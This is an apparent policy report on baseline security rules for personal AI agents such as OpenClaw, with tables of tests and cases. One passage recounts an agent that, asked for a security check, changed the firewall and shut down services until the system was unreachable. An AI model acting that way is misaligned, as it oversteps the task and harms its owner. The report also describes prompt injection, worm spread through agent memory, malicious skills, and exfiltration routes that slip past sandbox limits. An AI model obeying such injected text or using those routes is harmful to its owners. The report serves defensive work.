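| Safe defaults | The sandbox is on, and risky actions wait for the owner's approval | On a new copy, try to read a private file, send money and change the agent's standing instructions |
| Limited tokens | Each token permits only certain actions and expires | Use a copied calendar token to send email, then try it again after it expires |
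| Updates | Signed security updates install automatically unless the owner opts out | Offer the agent an altered update; leave another copy alone and see whether it gets the next fix |
| Support period | The supplier fixes flaws until a date it has published | Compare the dates of known flaws and fixes; set the clock past the end date and look for a warning |
| Flaw reports | A public channel accepts reports of any way to hijack the agent | Report a prompt injection and time the answer |
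| Skills | The registry checks skills before publishing them, and a recall disables installed copies | Submit a harmless imitation of known malware; recall an installed skill |
| Stop and clean | One control stops the agent, disconnects its accounts and restores a clean version | Plant an instruction in the agent's memory, clean the agent and restart it |
| Owner's log | The owner can see what the agent read, did and sent, and the agent cannot edit the record | Make the agent send a file to a test server, then look for the transfer in the log |
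| Untrusted text | Text from strangers cannot trigger a risky action without the owner's approval | Replace the model with a program that obeys every hidden instruction |

### Adapting the rules for devices

OpenClaw already comes close to meeting the first two rules on an ordinary laptop. Testers would still have to try every supported way of installing it, because the defaults differ in containers and on rented servers.

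The rule on safe defaults has to specify which actions count as risky. A short list might cover spending money, messaging strangers, installing software, and changing the agent's own settings or standing instructions. The last item is easy to overlook. When Zhang and colleagues limited which commands OpenClaw could run, AgentWorm kept spreading because the agent saved the worm's instructions with a file-writing tool that the limits did not cover. A rule that covers only commands could therefore leave a compliant agent infected.

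Testers also need to check what an agent does before it first asks for approval. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that let a downloaded project run commands before the user had said whether they trusted it. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Testers should also check which actions are exempt from approval. According to Spira and colleagues, the coding tool Cline ran Python scripts, which can do almost anything, without asking by default.

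The token rule would have to bind the services that issue tokens as well as the agents that use them. An email provider decides whether to offer a token that can read messages but not send them. If it offers only full access, the agent's developer can't ask for less.

A five-year support period like the Cyber Resilience Act's could work for an agent if it applied to the product rather than to each version. OpenClaw has published releases a day apart, and nobody could maintain hundreds of versions for five years. The rules could instead require the supplier to offer a secure version that owners can move to without losing their data. When support ends, an agent could disconnect itself from the owner's accounts until the owner decides what to do.

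A reporting channel is of little use if the people who run it reject reports of the most likely attacks. OpenClaw closed the HalluSquatting report because, under its security policy, an owner who installs a skill accepts whatever that skill does. The policy also excludes prompt injection unless the attack gets past a separate protection, such as a login or the sandbox. That is a reasonable way for a busy project to sort reports, but it would let an agent's developer provide the public channel that the UK requires of device manufacturers and still reject reports about hijacking.

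### Rules that devices did not need

#### Skills

An owner's approval of a skill usually covers far more than the skill's stated purpose. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at the security company Cato disguised ransomware as a skill for making GIFs. The user approved the skill once, and nothing limited that approval to making GIFs.

Skills should have to declare which files, websites and programs they need, and the agent should block everything else. The skill format has optional fields that could partly do this, but some agent programs ignore them, and skill authors rarely declare anything. Xiong and Zhang found 153,986 signs of sensitive capabilities in ClawHub's skills, but only 450 (0.3%) came from formal declarations, and the rest came from the skills' wording.

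A skill can also change after someone has checked it. In another demonstration that Li and colleagues describe, a skill relied on a separate software package without naming a version. The package could be harmless or nonexistent when a reviewer checked the skill, and the attacker could publish a malicious version later. Requiring developers to name an exact version would prevent this with almost no extra work.

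An owner's approval of a skill should likewise apply only to the version they approved. That rule would not have stopped Air Security's test, in which the skill's own files stayed the same but the web page it pointed to changed. The agent would also have to treat anything a skill fetches as untrusted text.

The skill format has no way to recall installed copies. A registry could publish a signed list of withdrawn skills, which every agent would check once an hour. The list should only be able to disable skills, so that someone who stole the registry's signing key could cause disruption but not install anything. Owners should be able to overrule a recall, since registries make mistakes.

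#### Cleaning and logs

Cleaning an agent requires a copy of its settings and memory from before the hijack. If an attacker plants an instruction on Monday and the owner notices on Friday, Thursday's backup contains the instruction too. An agent would therefore need to keep several dated copies and show the owner what changed between them. Restoring an older copy would erase some legitimate memories, but they are worth losing to get rid of the attacker.

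The rules would have to require a log of what the agent read and where it sent the information. In February 2026 the security company Mitiga published a skill that posed as a testing tool and copied a developer's entire project to an outside server. According to Li and colleagues, the attack took four interactions with the user and left the audit log empty.

### Why prompt injection needs a failure rate

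A tester can find a shared password by comparing two cameras, but no similar test can prove that a model will never follow hidden instructions. The same attack may fail nine times and work on the tenth, and attackers keep inventing new wording. A rule that required complete resistance would probably ban every current agent, while one that required "appropriate" resistance would be very hard to enforce.

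A regulator could instead set a maximum failure rate. For example, hostile text might be allowed to cause an unapproved payment, message or change of settings in no more than 1 of every 1,000 attempts. The result would depend heavily on how testers ran the attempts, so the rule would also have to fix the conditions:

- Testers attack the complete agent with its default settings. OpenClaw's results in the HalluSquatting tests varied widely from one model to another, so a result for the agent program alone would mean little.
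- They may try the same agent repeatedly. Counting only AgentWorm's first attempts would have made Kimi look almost twice as safe as it did after up to three.
- They know how the agent works and can change their attacks after each failure, as a real attacker would.
- The developer does not see the attacks in advance and so cannot train the model to resist only those.

If none of 3,000 attempts succeeds, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. If one succeeds, the tester needs about 4,700 attempts in total to reach the same conclusion. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Testing 3,000 small variations on one attack would reveal little about a different one.

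An attacker could build a botnet even if hostile emails worked only 0.1% of the time. If 10 million agents each read one, the attacker would gain control of 10,000 of them. If the attacker sent 1,000 different hostile emails to a single agent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked.

The rule on untrusted text is meant to limit the damage when the model fails, and it can be a yes-or-no rule. The tester assumes that the attacker has already fooled the model and replaces it with a simple program that obeys every instruction it reads, so the wording of the attack doesn't affect the result. The program then reads a hostile email and requests a payment. If the payment goes through without the owner's approval, the agent fails.

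This test covers only the actions on the list, and an attacker may find another way to do the same harm. When Spira and colleagues tested ZeroClaw, a personal assistant that works with OpenClaw's skills, it blocked the usual command for sending data to a website, but the agent instead opened the owner's browser at a web address containing the owner's conversation and the agent's memories. A rule that names one command is therefore weaker than a rule that covers every way of sending private data to a stranger.

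### How the rules would have worked in five cases

| Case | Most useful rules | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed instances | Access, unique secret | Mostly stopped |
| Token-theft flaw (CVE-2026-25253) | Limited tokens, updates | Not stopped, but less damage |
| ClawHavoc | Skills | Much smaller |
| AgentWorm | Safe defaults, untrusted text | Stopped |
| HalluSquatting | Skills, safe defaults | Partly stopped |

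Scans would still find copies of OpenClaw whose owners wanted remote access, but strangers could not log in. The remaining risk would come from owners who deliberately removed the login and from flaws in the login.

None of the eleven rules would have prevented the token theft. OpenClaw required a login and gave each installation its own token, but a mistake in its control page sent that token to the attacker. Baseline rules cannot anticipate every such mistake. But if everyday tokens could not change safety settings, the attacker could not have used the stolen one to switch off the approval prompts and the sandbox. Automatic updates would also have reduced how long the attack worked.

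The sandbox and approval prompts would have done little against ClawHavoc, because owners ran the fake helper program themselves. Checks before publication would have helped more, although ClawHub's automated check later passed a near-copy of the same trick. A daily limit on how many skills a new publisher could post would have been harder to get around. With a limit of five a day, the seven accounts that published 386 malicious skills on 31 January could have published at most 35. The attackers would have needed 78 accounts to publish all 386 that day.

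The evidence is strongest for AgentWorm, because the sandbox stopped every attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An owner who gave the sandbox permanent access to the agent's instruction files would lose this protection.

A sandbox would limit the harm from HalluSquatting to the owner but would not stop the downloaded code from connecting to the internet. Rules could also require agents to search for a project before each download and show the owner who published it. Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms could go further and forbid reuse of existing project names. That would cause trouble for many honest developers on GitHub, where unrelated projects often have the same name. Reserving the names that models are most likely to invent would be less disruptive.

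### Who would have to do what?

An agent may depend on several parties, such as a volunteer project that writes the program, a company that supplies the model, a stranger who writes a skill and another company that rents out the server. The rules should assign each duty to a party that can carry it out for many owners at once.

| Duty | Vendor-hosted agent | Agent that a company sells or installs for customers | Free agent from volunteers |
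|---|---|---|---|
| Access, secrets and safe defaults | Provider | Company | Volunteers, for the official version |
| Updates and support | Provider | Company, for the full support period | Signed releases, but no guaranteed period |
| Limited tokens | Provider and the connected services | Company and the connected services | Mainly the connected services |
| Skill checks and recall | Registry | Registry | Registry |
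| Injection tests | Provider | Company | Model provider or a sponsor |
| Stop, clean and log | Provider | Company, with the hosting company's help | Volunteers build the controls; the owner uses them |

Volunteers can reasonably choose safe defaults, because they make that choice once for everyone, but they can't be expected to promise to fix flaws for five years. A hosting company that offers OpenClaw as a ready-made service earns money from the agent and knows its customers, so it should take on the duties that the volunteers can't. This would cover many of the riskiest copies, since nearly all the exposed copies Hunt.io counted ran on hosting or cloud networks.

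Self-hosted agents are hard to test for prompt injection because owners can choose among many models. Their developers could publish results for the models they recommend and have the agent warn anyone who picks an untested one. A model provider could help by testing its model with the most popular agents, but it should not be responsible for a hijack that happened because someone else turned off the sandbox.

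Nobody had a clear duty to act on the HalluSquatting report. Some companies declined it or passed it to another team. Anthropic closed it because the affected agents were other companies' products and its programme excluded invented names. It directed the researchers to a different address, but they had received no reply from there when they published. xAI also sent them elsewhere. A simple remedy would be to require whoever receives a report to forward it to the party that can fix the flaw, and to tell the researcher who that is.

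### Costs, lost usefulness and evasion

Zhang and colleagues cite one OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals. Over a year that would be at least 120 hours, more than many people save by having an agent. Li and colleagues compare the problem to one in early versions of Android, where users approved permission requests without reading them.

Badly built approvals can make an agent less secure. Zhang and colleagues found a bug report in which a user chose "Always Allow" for a harmless command that displays the current user's name. OpenClaw then permanently approved the program that runs all other commands. The rule would therefore have to limit a permanent approval to what the owner saw.

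Requiring approval only for a short list of risky actions would reduce the number of prompts. The sandbox could provide most of the remaining protection without prompts, but it would interfere with skills that need to read and change files all over the computer. Granting access one folder at a time is a workable compromise. An agent that files electricity bills needs access to the tax folder but not to the owner's photographs.

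Requiring agents to get approval before making changes would also help owners who are never attacked. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, describes a user who asked an agent for a basic security check. The agent changed the firewall and shut down services until nobody could reach the system. Requiring approval before the first change could have prevented this.

Checking skills by hand would be expensive but possible for a company. ClawHub grew by about 350 skills a day between March and June 2026. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 87 hours a day, or 11 full-time reviewers. By early July growth had slowed to about 130 a day, which four reviewers could handle. The real cost would be higher because these figures leave out skills that disappeared between the counts and new versions of existing skills. A small volunteer registry could not afford it, so the duty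 might apply only above a certain number of downloads.

Outsiders could not certify every version of an agent. OpenClaw's developers, for example, recorded 16,832 changes to its code in May 2026, more than 540 a day. A practical alternative would be to require automatic tests before each release, and occasional outside audits to check that the tests work. Even audits would favour companies like Meta and OpenAI, which can pay for them more easily than small competitors can.

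Anyone can copy an open-source agent's code, remove the protections and publish the result. A law could not prevent this without restricting open-source software much more broadly, and security researchers have good reasons to run agents without protections. The rules should therefore apply to the official version and to companies that supply modified versions to customers. A company might still try to avoid the rules by calling its agent a developer toolkit, so coverage would have to depend on how people use a product as well as on its label.

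Owners can also undo safe defaults. Deng and colleagues note that OpenClaw lets them switch off the sandbox and plugin signature checks. Banning such changes would make the agent less useful and be hard to enforce on someone's own computer. The agent could instead turn the protection back on after an hour unless the owner extended the exception. Someone who switched it off because of a bad online guide and forgot to turn it back on would then be at risk for an hour rather than for as long as the agent ran.

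Attackers would adapt, as they did when default passwords became less common on devices. If registries checked skills carefully, criminals might buy popular skills from their authors and change them later. The rules would still make attacks harder, particularly if they closed several routes at once. Detailed tests should go in a technical standard that experts can revise every few months, because a legislature would take years to respond to a new attack.

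### How existing standards compare

The most relevant standard is EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted in December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for AI across its whole life cycle. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It is binding only if a law or contract refers to it. The table, based on ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), compares the standard with the eleven rules.

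| Rule | What EN 304 223 contains |
|---|---|
| Access | Organisations must choose suitable access controls; nothing on defaults |
| Unique secret | Nothing |
| Safe defaults | Human oversight recommended; nothing on defaults |
| Limited tokens | The system gets only the permissions it needs; no expiry |
| Updates | Security updates required "where possible"; not necessarily automatic |
| Support period | Nothing |
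| Flaw reports | A clear public policy required |
| Skills | Risk checks on outside components; no recall |
| Stop and clean | A recovery plan required; ability to restore a good state recommended |
| Owner's log | Operators must keep logs; no right for owners to read them |
| Untrusted text | Systems must withstand attacks; no test or failure rate |

The ETSI standard is useful for companies, but it leaves a gap for self-hosted agents. It gives many duties, including logging and delivering updates, to "system operators", which it defines as businesses and organisations, while consumers count as end-users. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home does the operator's job, but the standard doesn't seem to give the operator's duties to anyone in that case. ETSI also notes that some of the developers' duties apply less to systems that use open-source models.

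OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, has one for agent skills, which Li and colleagues describe as a list for practitioners. Developers can use such a list to learn what to look for, but it doesn't set a minimum that every product must meet.

The US standards institute, NIST, is working on several parts of the problem. The law firm Pillsbury thinks a NIST initiative on agent standards could lead to guidance that affects what buyers require from suppliers. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce them. Comments are open until 18 December. A shared classification would make a failure-rate test easier to write, because testers must first agree on what counts as one type of attack. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents prove their identity and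 receive permission to act, which is relevant to the token rule.

The closest US guidance on stopping an agent that misbehaves is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and checking that containment works before restarting. A provider could use the same steps to clean a hijacked personal agent. But the guidance defines an incident as something that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do, so it would not cover an agent following a criminal's orders.
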